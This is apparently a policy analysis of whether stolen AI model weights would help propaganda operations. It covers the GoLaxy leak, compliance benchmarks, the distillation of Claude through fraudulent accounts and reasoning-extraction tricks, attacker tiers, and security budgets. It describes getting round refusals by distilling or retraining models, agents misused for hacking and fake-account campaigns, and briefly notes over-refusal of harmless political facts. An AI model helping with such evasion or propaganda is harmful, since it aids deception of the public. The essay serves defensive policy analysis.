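Leaked documents from the Chinese company GoLaxy describe a system for profiling people and talking to them through fake personas. Goldstein and Benson made the archive public through Vanderbilt University in *The GoLaxy Documents*. The archive is 399 pages long, according to The Online Citizen's *Leaked documents expose China's AI-powered surveillance and influence network targeting Taiwan* (2026), and the main product it describes is an "Intelligent Propaganda System" called GoPro. The system collects millions of data points a day, according to Lawfare, and SC Media reports that the company uses DeepSeek.

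The company's targets may extend beyond Taiwan and Hong Kong. According to an essay in The Salt Lake Tribune (2025), GoLaxy had profiles of at least 117 members of the US Congress and more than 2,000 other American political figures and thought leaders. GoLaxy denies collecting data on US officials. A research institute of the state-run Chinese Academy of Sciences founded the company in 2010. Researchers say the documents show that it worked with senior intelligence, party and military bodies, but Defense One (2025) notes that nobody has publicly confirmed direct government control. The German Marshall Fund's *Outsourcing Influence* (2026) describes GoLaxy as part of a wider industry of private firms that the Chinese state relies on for censorship, surveillance and propaganda.

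The documents are good evidence that a well-connected contractor thought it could build such a system around a domestic model, but weaker evidence that the system works as well as the company claims. Even if everything in them is true, a language model handles only part of the job. Stolen weights might improve what GoLaxy's personas write, but they would not provide the data, accounts or followers.

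### Whether free models cooperate

An operator might still want to steal a model if free ones refused to write propaganda. InfoOps Bench tests whether models refuse. Each week its software reads about a million items from outlets and accounts tied to Russia, China and Iran, and extracts specific claims. It discards duplicates and anything that fact-checking rates as true, scores the rest for the harm they would do if people believed them, and samples 50. Quelle and colleagues then ask each model to write a social media post supporting each sampled claim, using four framings that range from a bare request to a role such as news influencer.

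A second model judges the replies. A reply counts as compliance if it contains the claim at full strength or makes it worse, for example by inventing a source. The second model's verdicts matched those of human reviewers 92.3 per cent of the time. The table shows nine of the 17 models in the July 2026 results.

| Model | Weights | Compliance | Made the claim worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Closed | 9.0% | 1.1% |
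| Claude Opus 5 | Closed | 13.2% | 0.5% |
| Kimi K3 | Open | 25.3% | 0.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Closed | 44.5% | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Open | 61.7% | 17.3% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | Closed | 63.8% | 1.5% |
| GLM 5.2 | Open | 75.6% | 6.1% |
| Gemma 4 31B | Open | 78.3% | 9.5% |
| Ministral 14B | Open | 90.7% | 62.2% |

The most telling result is for GLM 5.2, which was among the strongest open-weight models when Quelle and colleagues tested it and complied three-quarters of the time. Operators didn't need elaborate cover stories, since the bare request worked best overall. Kimi K3 refused much more often. Anyone who has its weights can train it to stop refusing, but that would be expensive with such a large model.

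Some of the low scores reflect caution about politics in general. Claude Haiku 4.5 complied with only 70 per cent of requests to post harmless facts, such as France hosting the 2024 Olympics. Moonshot's service blocked 55 of 200 prompts critical of China before Kimi K3 could answer them, and a privately run copy would not have that filter.

InfoOps Bench used only English, and refusals are probably rarer in many other languages. Its results are a good reason to doubt that an operator would steal model weights to avoid refusals.

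*AI Propaganda factories with language models* suggests that refusals are even less of an obstacle with small models that run on ordinary hardware. Olejnik tested four models, none known to have more than 30 billion parameters. Each took on eight political personas and responded to 180 discussions from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, either replying to the original post or arguing with the comment that had changed the poster's mind. None of the 11,520 replies was a refusal.

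An automated judge scored the models between 4.1 and 4.4 out of 5, on average, for staying in character. Arguing made the models' replies more extreme. The share of replies from far-left and far-right personas that the judge rated as strongly ideological rose from 42–64 per cent, depending on the model, to 69–85 per cent.

The models were worse at following length instructions. When replying to an original post, they came within 20 per cent of the 300-character target in at most a quarter of cases. One weakness of the study is that the judge was also one of the four models tested, although it did not rate its own persona replies highest. None of the four was a frontier model, so the study leaves open whether larger models would be better at routine posting.

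Olejnik argues that covert operators can't safely rely on someone else's servers, which should lead them to use small private models. But the takedown reports show that many operators use commercial services anyway. They may be careless, or they may think a better or more convenient model is worth the risk of losing an account.

### Distillation as a substitute for theft

Distillation gives a developer some of a frontier model's abilities without access to its weights. Anthropic says seven laboratories based in China covertly distilled Claude in 2026, mostly through networks of fraudulent accounts, although some bought records of other people's conversations. Anthropic published counts for five of the seven.

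| Laboratory | Exchanges observed | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot | Over 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Zhipu, known abroad as Z.ai | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |

That is about 190 million exchanges, roughly four-fifths of them Alibaba's. The laboratories wanted Claude's written reasoning, which is more useful for training than its answers alone. Claude's output normally doesn't include its full reasoning, so they looked for tricks to extract it. One laboratory tested more than 12,000 requests, each with a different technique, and scaled up the few that worked.

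Distilling Claude would cost far too much for a propaganda office that only needs posts, for the same reason that Musser found little economic case for training a custom model. But the office doesn't have to do it, because several of these laboratories release weights that anyone can download. Claude's safeguards do not transfer to a model distilled from it, so operators may get some of Claude's ability without its refusals.

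Anthropic has a commercial interest in stopping distillation, and it doesn't report how much the collected exchanges improved any particular model. The laboratories mainly wanted coding, reasoning and the ability to carry out long tasks, so any benefit for persuasion would be a side effect. Better reasoning and coding could still help an operator build and manage fake accounts.

Distillation also has limits that theft does not. Zhipu tried to copy Claude Fable's cyber skills and gave up after Anthropic's safeguards spoiled the results. Anthropic has seen no attempts to distil Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which the general public cannot use. Distilling a model requires sending it questions, so someone without access to a restricted or unreleased model can copy it only by stealing the weights.

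### What only a stolen copy provides

A stolen copy would free an operator from outside monitoring and bans and let it retrain the model, but an open-weight model offers the same freedoms. Theft would add the stolen model's lead in capability over open-weight models, which the operator could use unobserved. Retraining might increase that lead. In the persuasion experiments, post-training often mattered more than size, and a thief could tune a frontier model for propaganda in ways that its developer would not allow. However, the one method that researchers tried on both frontier and open-weight models helped the open-weight models much more, so retraining could narrow the lead instead.

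The thief's lead would also be temporary. Suppose a thief copies a model on its release day, when the best open-weight model is six months behind, and takes two months to get the copy running. If open-weight models keep improving at the same pace, the thief has a shrinking advantage for four months before an open-weight model is as good. Four months is long enough for an election campaign, but many successful fake accounts took months just to build a following. To stay ahead for longer, the thief would have to steal again or improve the copy.

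### Who could steal weights

The RAND report *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024) sorts attackers into five categories by the resources they can put into one operation.

| Category | Typical attacker | People and time | Budget up to |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | Amateurs | One person, several days | $1,000 |
| Two | Professional opportunists | One person, several weeks | $10,000 |
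| Three | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten professionals, several months | $1 million |
| Four | Leading cyber-capable institutions, standard operation | 100 people, a year | $10 million |
| Five | The most capable institutions, top-priority operation | 1,000 people, several years | $1 billion |

RAND's five security levels match these categories. A developer at level three can probably stop attackers in category three and below, but a state could still get in. The Kenyan marketer and the Bangladeshi fake-news operator are presumably in the first two categories, and an ordinary advertising agency such as LKM probably is too. Major intelligence services can mount category four operations, and a few can mount category five operations.

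Cheaper posts alone would never justify a $10 million operation. At the averages of Musser's ranges, a slightly more reliable commercial model saves about $96,000 on 10 million posts compared with a free one, so a state would have to publish more than a billion posts to recover its money. That would take over two years even at the Chinese government's estimated rate of 448 million fabricated comments a year, and by then a free model would have caught up.

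But a state could steal weights for other purposes, such as hacking or its own AI research, and then give its propagandists a copy. The theft wouldn't have to be justified by its value for propaganda, so all that would matter is whether the copy helps. The state might also decide not to share it. An intelligence service would have good reason to keep a stolen model away from hundreds of provincial operators, since at least one of them pasted internal reports into ChatGPT.

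### Strong states and weak actors

The main argument is that states able to steal weights already have good substitutes, while the weaker actors who would gain more can rarely steal or run them. The evidence that capable states have substitutes is strongest for China. It has domestic models a few months behind the frontier and thousands of fake accounts, and its campaign in the Takaichi case went ahead after a model refused to help. That campaign failed to attract an audience, and better text would not have changed that.

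Russia fits less well, because it could both steal a frontier model and gain more from it than China would. Its intelligence services are among the best hackers in the world, and Anthropic describes an operation consistent with Russian state espionage that used Claude to rebuild its malware whenever security software detected it. Russia would gain more because its influence operators mostly use AI tools from the open market, as Hanhijärvi found, although free Chinese models would limit the gain.

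Individuals would gain the most capability from a stolen frontier model, because the models they can run at home are further behind. Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer hardware match the frontier within a year, a longer lag than for the largest open-weight models. But someone who can't run the largest open-weight models couldn't run a stolen frontier model either, so unless someone else hosted it, they would be better off with an ordinary account from an AI provider.

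Weak actors could get a copy of the weights without stealing it themselves. A state might share its stolen copy with contractors, who often have working networks of accounts. A criminal group might sell access, though buyers probably would not always get what they paid for, judging by the fraudulent Claude resellers. Someone could also post the weights online. Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model to approved researchers in February 2023, and the weights were circulating publicly within about a week.

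After a public leak, the stolen model is effectively an open-weight model, and the thief loses its lead because everyone else has access to the model too. The people who gain most are those who have audiences but poor models, such as a party with popular Facebook pages in a language that free models handle badly. A lone activist with no followers would gain little, because they would still lack an audience for the better text.

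RAND's categories may also understate what weaker attackers can do now. Anthropic says AI has collapsed the gap in labour and tools between state hackers and individuals, and some of the break-ins it describes took two or three hours. Those victims were ordinary companies, and the attackers used familiar methods such as stolen passwords. An AI developer that guards its weights well should be much harder to steal from. But an insider needs no hacking skill, which is why RAND puts insiders in the same category as crime syndicates.

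### When the lead would matter more

A lead in capability too small to notice in a single post could matter more if AI agents ran whole campaigns. Suppose a campaign takes 100 steps and one mistake ruins it. An agent that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time would finish 37 per cent of its campaigns, nearly three times the 13 per cent finished by an agent that gets each step right 98 per cent of the time.

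Real campaigns leave more room for error, because an agent that fails to open an account can try again and a person can step in when it gets stuck. The autonomous campaigns that the *New York Times* reported in 2026 ran on Chinese open-weight models, so an agent doesn't need a frontier model to be useful. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) describes Kimi K3 and GLM 5.3 as capable of many of the same coding and agentic tasks as closed models. But Clark reports that open models' lag in cyber grows somewhat on longer tasks, which are the better comparison for an autonomous campaign.

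Frontier agents would add most if they could help with distribution, for example by keeping a thousand fake accounts active for a year, each with real followers. Operators have already tried parts of this with commercial models. The exiled Iranian opposition movement used a shared Claude-based agent with long-term memory files, so that it could keep producing content without a person directing each session. Anthropic could ban the movement's Claude accounts, but it could not have cut off access if the movement had been running a stolen copy of the model. No one has tested whether a frontier agent can keep fake accounts active longer than a good open-weight agent can.

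The lag could also grow. Chinese developers might stop releasing their best weights, or American ones might get better at blocking distillation. Anthropic now summarises Claude's reasoning so that stolen transcripts are less useful for training. Developers might also withhold more of their strongest models from the public, as Anthropic does with Mythos, and then neither disguised accounts nor distillation would be a substitute for stolen weights.

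Epoch's estimate of how far free models lag behind the frontier in general rose from three months to four between October 2025 and May 2026, while the UK institute's estimate for cyber fell over a similar period, so there is no clear trend. But the argument that theft adds little depends on free models staying close to the frontier. A two-year lag would badly weaken that argument, particularly for Russia.

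| Actor | Best alternatives | What a stolen copy would probably add | Evidence | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese state agencies | Domestic and open-weight models | Little for routine posting, perhaps some help with foreign languages | The Takaichi campaign went ahead after a refusal, and open-weight models trail by months | Better text would not have found it an audience |
| Russian state agencies | Foreign open-weight models, disguised accounts | Somewhat more than for China | Operators mostly use tools from the open market | Chinese open-weight models cover most routine needs |
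| Iranian state institutions | Disguised accounts, open-weight models | Privacy and continuity, plus a modest lead | Anthropic identified three institutions partly from what they typed | An open-weight model would give them most of the benefit |
| Contractors | Commercial accounts, open-weight models | A moderate gain if a state shares or sells a copy | GoLaxy reportedly built its system around DeepSeek | Most could not steal a copy, and hosting one would be a large expense |
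| Individuals and small groups | Small open-weight models, commercial accounts | The largest gain in capability, if someone else hosts the model | Small models stayed in character and never refused in Olejnik's tests | With few followers, they would gain little reach |
| Any actor using autonomous agents | Open-weight agents | Unknown, and possibly large | The agent campaigns reported in 2026 were crude and ran on open-weight models | The gain depends on whether better agents can build real audiences |

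## What the evidence implies for security priorities

A safeguard is worth buying if the harm it prevents, after operators have switched to substitutes, is greater than its cost. For a safeguard that keeps an actor away from a model, the rule is:

Value = q × (H₁ − H₂) − C

Here q is the reduction in the chance that the actor gets to use the model, H₁ is the harm it would do with the model, H₂ is the harm it would do with its best alternative, and C is the cost, including delays to legitimate work. The difference in brackets is the marginal uplift, measured in harm.

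Suppose a state's influence campaign would do $10 million of harm with a stolen frontier model and $9.5 million with a free one. Security that cuts the chance of theft by 20 percentage points then prevents $100,000 of harm on average. An analyst who compared the stolen model with no AI at all, and thought the campaign would do $2 million of harm without AI, would value the same security at $1.6 million and might pay sixteen times what it is worth.

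Nobody can reliably estimate the harm from propaganda in dollars. The rule is still useful because applying it requires the buyer to ask what the operators will do next, and the answer is often fairly clear.

### Which actors each safeguard constrains

Protecting weights mainly constrains actors who could steal a model and have no good substitute. Russia is the most plausible state in that position, while China's propagandists would lose little without stolen weights. Measures against insiders and criminals, who might sell or leak a copy, cost far less than stopping a major intelligence service. The controls that Anthropic (2026) lists include temporary access that several people must approve, and decoy weight files that reveal an intruder who touches them.

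**Detecting misuse on accounts** constrains operators who depend on a company's service, such as the Iranian institutions, many contractors and most individuals. At most, they lose the advantage the service gave them over a free model. Detection also produces evidence, which a company loses if it bans an operator at the first sign of trouble. Watching long enough to identify the operator's social media accounts and warn the platforms may do more good, although the operator keeps working in the meantime. An account may also belong to someone innocent. In one of the cyber cases Anthropic describes, an attacker spent about three weeks using a key stolen from a paying customer.

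**Sharing indicators**, such as account names, web domains and payment details, makes bans harder to escape. It hinders people who switch from one company's AI models to another's, like the Kenyan marketer whom Anthropic found through a tip from OpenAI. Sharing costs little, but companies may pass on details of users who did nothing wrong. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, announced plans in 2026 to share information with more kinds of outside organisations, according to Anthropic (2026). Companies that host open-weight models would be especially useful partners, because they serve some of the operators that AI developers can't see.

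**Limiting access to persuasion-tuned models** constrains individuals and small firms, but a state can easily afford to collect the training conversations itself. Developers have the most control over their own fine-tuning services. The benefit is probably small, because in the 2025 persuasion experiments a plain instruction to use facts increased persuasion about as much as a reward model did. The limits would also hinder researchers who study persuasion.

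**Action by social platforms** constrains nearly everyone who relies on fake accounts, including strong states, because it makes reaching people more expensive. In the earlier example with invented prices, taking away the better model raises the cost of persuading one person by 20 per cent, while doubling the price of starting a conversation raises it by 99 per cent. Platforms have much less effect on an operator with its own radio station, like the one in Bangui. They also sometimes remove real people's accounts.

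**Exposing contractors and front organisations** constrains firms that have other clients to lose and operations that need real people to trust them. Some of Dark Clark's unwitting researchers might have left if they had known whom they worked for. Exposure constrains a government department less. Sanctions haven't reliably stopped contractors. The European Union sanctioned the Social Design Agency, a Russian firm behind a campaign of cloned news sites called Doppelganger, in July 2023, and the United States followed in March 2024. The campaign continued, and in September 2024 the Department of Justice seized 32 of its web domains.

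Investigators can avoid exaggerating an operation's power by publishing what they know about its real audience.

| Safeguard | Constrains most | Usual way round it |
|---|---|---|
| Protecting weights | Thieves without a good substitute, insiders, criminal sellers | Open-weight or domestic models |
| Detecting misuse | Users of commercial services | New accounts, then open-weight models |
| Sharing indicators | Operators who move between companies | Fresh identities, private hardware |
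| Limiting persuasion-tuned models | Individuals and small firms | Better prompts, or tuning a free model |
| Platform action | Anyone who relies on fake accounts | Owned media, real influencers, slower and more lifelike accounts |
| Exposing contractors and fronts | Commercial firms, fake think tanks and outlets | A new company name |

If influence operations were the only concern, platform action would probably deserve funding first, because most operations fail at distribution. Sharing indicators would be a good second choice because it costs so little. No one has measured how much harm any of these safeguards prevents, so this ranking is based on where the bottleneck seems to be.

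### An invented budget

An AI developer can't run a social platform, but it can divide its security budget between protecting its weights and detecting misuse. Suppose it has $4 million and cares only about influence operations. Every figure in this example is invented.

Without extra spending, the chance that someone steals the weights this year is 20 per cent. The first $2 million spent on weight security lowers it to 10 per cent, and the next $2 million to 5 per cent. Operators with disguised accounts do $10 million more harm a year than they would with free models. The first $2 million spent on detection prevents 40 per cent of that extra harm, and the next $2 million another 20 per cent.

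The developer is unsure how much more harm a thief would do with the stolen weights than with the best alternative. The low estimate is $10 million, the same as for the disguised accounts. The high estimate is $100 million, because the thief could retrain the model and run thousands of agents that nobody could switch off.

| Split of the $4 million | Harm prevented, low estimate | Harm prevented, high estimate | Low estimate plus $500 million of harm from other uses |
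|---|---|---|---|
| All on weight security | $1.5 million | $15 million | $76.5 million |
| Half on each | $5 million | $14 million | $55 million |
| All on detection | $6 million | $6 million | $6 million |

The developer should spend everything on detection if the low estimate is right, and everything on weight security if the high estimate is right. Detection is the best choice when a theft adds up to $20 million of harm, an even split is best between $20 million and $80 million, and weight security is best above that. A developer that can't tell which estimate is right should probably split the money evenly, since that prevents only $1 million less harm than the best choice in either case. Spending everything on the wrong safeguard prevents $4.5 million or $9 million less, depending on which estimate is right.

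The choice between detecting disguised accounts and securing model weights depends on how much more a stolen copy adds than a disguised account does. If frontier models were ten times as useful to propagandists by either route, both safeguards would be worth ten times as much, and detection would still be the better investment on the low estimate. Evidence that a new model is more persuasive should therefore have little effect on how the budget is divided, while evidence that unsupervised agents can do something that monitored accounts can't should have a large effect.

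The last column adds harm from hacking, weapons or AI research. With that harm included, weight security ranks first by a wide margin, even if stolen weights add almost nothing to influence operations.

### Stronger reasons to protect weights

A better model adds more directly to the damage from hacking than from influence operations, because a hacker doesn't need an audience. In a case that Anthropic links to the ShinyHunters criminal group, intruders broke into a software company, extracted data belonging to about 200 of its customers and collected login tokens for more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours. AI agents did nearly all the work. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that its Astra model was the first to reach the company's Critical level for cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the model can, with the right tools, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems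 and exploit them without a person guiding each step. Free models also lag further behind frontier models in cyber than in general ability, so stolen weights would give a thief a larger advantage over the best free model in hacking.

The possible harm from biological weapons is so large that even a small increase in its probability can justify a lot of spending on security. A thief who stole a model that automates AI research could use it to build better models. With enough computing power, the thief might stay ahead of free models, whereas a propagandist's advantage from stolen weights shrinks as free models catch up.

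Tighter security can also delay development substantially and use a lot of computing power. After its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI paused one kind of training for two weeks and held back its largest planned run. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that the new monitoring uses about 20 per cent as much computing power as the activity it monitors. These measures were mainly meant to contain the company's own models, but isolating networks and restricting access also make theft harder. Delays like these are worth accepting to protect a model that can break into well-defended systems, but not just to prevent better propaganda.

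There are three serious arguments for weighing influence operations more heavily.

Once model weights are stolen, the developer can't cut off the thief's access the way it can ban an account. This loss of control matters most for abilities that developers withhold from the public, and less for writing posts, which free models already do well.

A stolen copy of a model can also be used for many purposes, such as hacking and propaganda, and the same security measures protect against all of them. For most frontier models, it therefore matters less whether the risk of influence operations alone would justify those measures. The question still matters for a model that is unusually persuasive but weak at everything else, and for anyone who cites election interference as the main reason for expensive security.

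Agents are the most likely reason for this conclusion to change. If they learn to build real followings for fake accounts, a stolen model could be far more useful than access the developer monitors, as in the high estimate above. Good security takes a long time to build, so a developer that waits for proof may be too late. Anthropic gave a similar reason in May 2025, when it activated stronger protections for a new model before establishing that the model needed them. It wanted to have the protections ready and to improve them through use. This is a reasonable case for preparing early, but the agent campaigns reported so far are crude. The case is stronger for cyber and AI research, where agents are already effective.

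### Persuasion in developers' safety frameworks

The large AI developers publish frameworks that list the abilities they consider dangerous and the protections each one requires. OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, tracked persuasion alongside cybersecurity, weapons and autonomy. Its top level for persuasion was a model that could convince almost anyone to act against their own interests (quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*).

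OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dropped persuasion from its tracked risks in April. The new version tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could do with 2021 tools, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Severe means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI decided that persuasion did not meet these criteria and said that many of the problems needed society-wide solutions. It planned to handle persuasion risks through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. Fortune (2025) reported that experts disagreed about the new framework as a whole. Some praised its clearer categories, while Mowshowitz objected that OpenAI had downgraded or excluded key risks.

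For elections in rich democracies, the evidence mostly supports OpenAI's decision. States already ran large campaigns in 2021, persuasion fades, and corrections can reverse it. The decision is harder to defend for countries where propaganda might set off mass violence. Thousands of people could die there, and researchers have hardly studied how much influence operations contribute to such violence.

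Manipulation returned in May 2026 in a separate document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets legal requirements in California and the European Union. The framework lists harmful manipulation, including influence operations and election interference, as one of four systemic risks. The EU's code of practice for advanced models names the same four, so European rules are probably why manipulation returned. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and sets no capability levels for it, though it does for the other three risks. The company thinks monitoring after release will often work better than testing beforehand. Monitoring is suited to detecting disguised accounts, but it can't detect what someone does with a stolen copy of a model.

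The older framework remains in use and still excludes persuasion. OpenAI (2026) called it the foundation of the company's approach when publishing the new document, and used it to rate Astra in September. The company had said in August that it would revise the older framework.

In September 2025, Google DeepMind added an exploratory threshold to its *Frontier Safety Framework* for models that can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes settings, enough to make severe harm more likely. It recommended security level 2 on RAND's scale for these models, which is meant to stop professional opportunists. Google DeepMind reasoned that this kind of harm develops slowly and that societies can defend themselves, so security that greatly slows innovation would not be worth it.

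Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published in April and still the latest version in July, raised this to a new level called 2+. Level 2+ adds protections against insiders and well-resourced criminals, including background checks and teams that look for threats from staff. Google DeepMind also moved its cyber and weapons thresholds from 2 to 2+, so it still recommends the same protection for all three. It argues that the people who would gain most from help with weapons are unlikely to be skilled thieves, and that defenders can use AI against cyberattacks. It recommends higher levels only for AI research, with level 3 for a model that has substantially accelerated progress and level 4 for one that can replace whole research teams. In *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, frontierrisk welcomed level 2+ but criticised the framework's reliance on the company's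 own judgement.

Google DeepMind's threshold and experiments both use a baseline without generative AI. In the experiments, some participants talk to a model that steers them, others get material that involves no AI, and researchers compare the two groups' attitudes and behaviour (Google DeepMind, 2026). A model could therefore cross the threshold while adding nothing to what a free model offers. The framework deals with this later, by allowing weaker security when less protected public models are about as capable. OpenAI has a similar clause for the risks it tracks, but it must announce any change and keep its safeguards stronger than those of the developer whose model prompted the change.

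Anthropic's main policy, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), has no threshold for persuasion in the version that took effect in July. Its recommendations for protecting weights concern chemical and biological weapons and automated research. For models that help people with basic training make known weapons, it calls for precautions against opportunistic theft. For models that could replace the rare experts needed to design new weapons, or that automate the work of top research teams, it recommends security at roughly RAND's level 4. These recommendations are for the whole industry, and Anthropic does not promise to meet them alone. Anthropic's separate compliance framework does cover harmful manipulation.

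| Developer | Where manipulation appears in 2026 | Weight security recommended for it | Risks tied to the strictest weight security |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Legal compliance framework only | No specific level | Biological and chemical weapons, cyber, AI self-improvement |
| Google DeepMind | Main framework, as an exploratory threshold | Level 2+, as for cyber and weapons | Full automation of AI research (level 4) |
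| Anthropic | Legal compliance framework only | None in its main policy | New chemical or biological weapons, automated research (about level 4) |

All three companies treat AI research, but not manipulation, as a reason for the strictest security. They disagree about cyber and weapons risks. Google DeepMind's position is a reason to question whether these risks clearly justify more protection than propaganda does, although the company made its recommendation before Astra reached OpenAI's Critical level.

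### Public defences

OpenAI and Google DeepMind both rely partly on society to deal with manipulation. In the United States, the federal part of that defence shrank sharply in 2025.

In February, Attorney General Pam Bondi disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force, which had investigated covert campaigns since 2017. She also told prosecutors to bring criminal charges under the foreign agent laws only for conduct resembling traditional espionage, which makes it harder to prosecute contractors. The same month, the federal cybersecurity agency CISA put staff who worked on election disinformation on leave. In April, Secretary of State Marco Rubio closed the State Department's office for countering foreign disinformation, accusing it of censoring Americans. Its predecessor, the Global Engagement Center, had about 120 staff and a $61 million budget before Congress let its authority lapse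 in December 2024. In August, Director of National Intelligence Tulsi Gabbard announced that the Foreign Malign Influence Center would no longer be a separate body and that other parts of her office would take over its main functions.

These offices could use secret intelligence to attribute a campaign and announce it with official authority, which companies can't do. In October 2024, a video appeared to show someone destroying ballots for Trump in Pennsylvania. The next day, the FBI, CISA and the intelligence director's office announced that Russians had made it. Nobody measured how many votes or beliefs such warnings protected, so the harm from closing the offices is as hard to estimate as the harm from the operations. But attribution was cheap compared with the strictest weight security, and it worked whatever model the operators used.

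The European Union has kept more of its defences and added to them. Its diplomatic service tracks foreign manipulation and runs an alert system through which member states have shared warnings since 2019. The Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce risks to elections, and allows fines of up to 6 per cent of global turnover. In December 2024 the European Commission opened a case against TikTok over its handling of the Romanian election. A voluntary code on disinformation became part of the Act's framework in July 2025, though X had left the code two years earlier. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a European Centre for Democratic Resilience, where member states could choose to pool their expertise.

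European law puts pressure on both AI developers and platforms, while sanctions target contractors. The platform rules probably matter most for influence operations, because they apply to distribution, whichever model the operator used. Sanctions have had less visible effect. Chatbots were still citing the Pravda network's sites a year after the EU sanctioned the company behind it.
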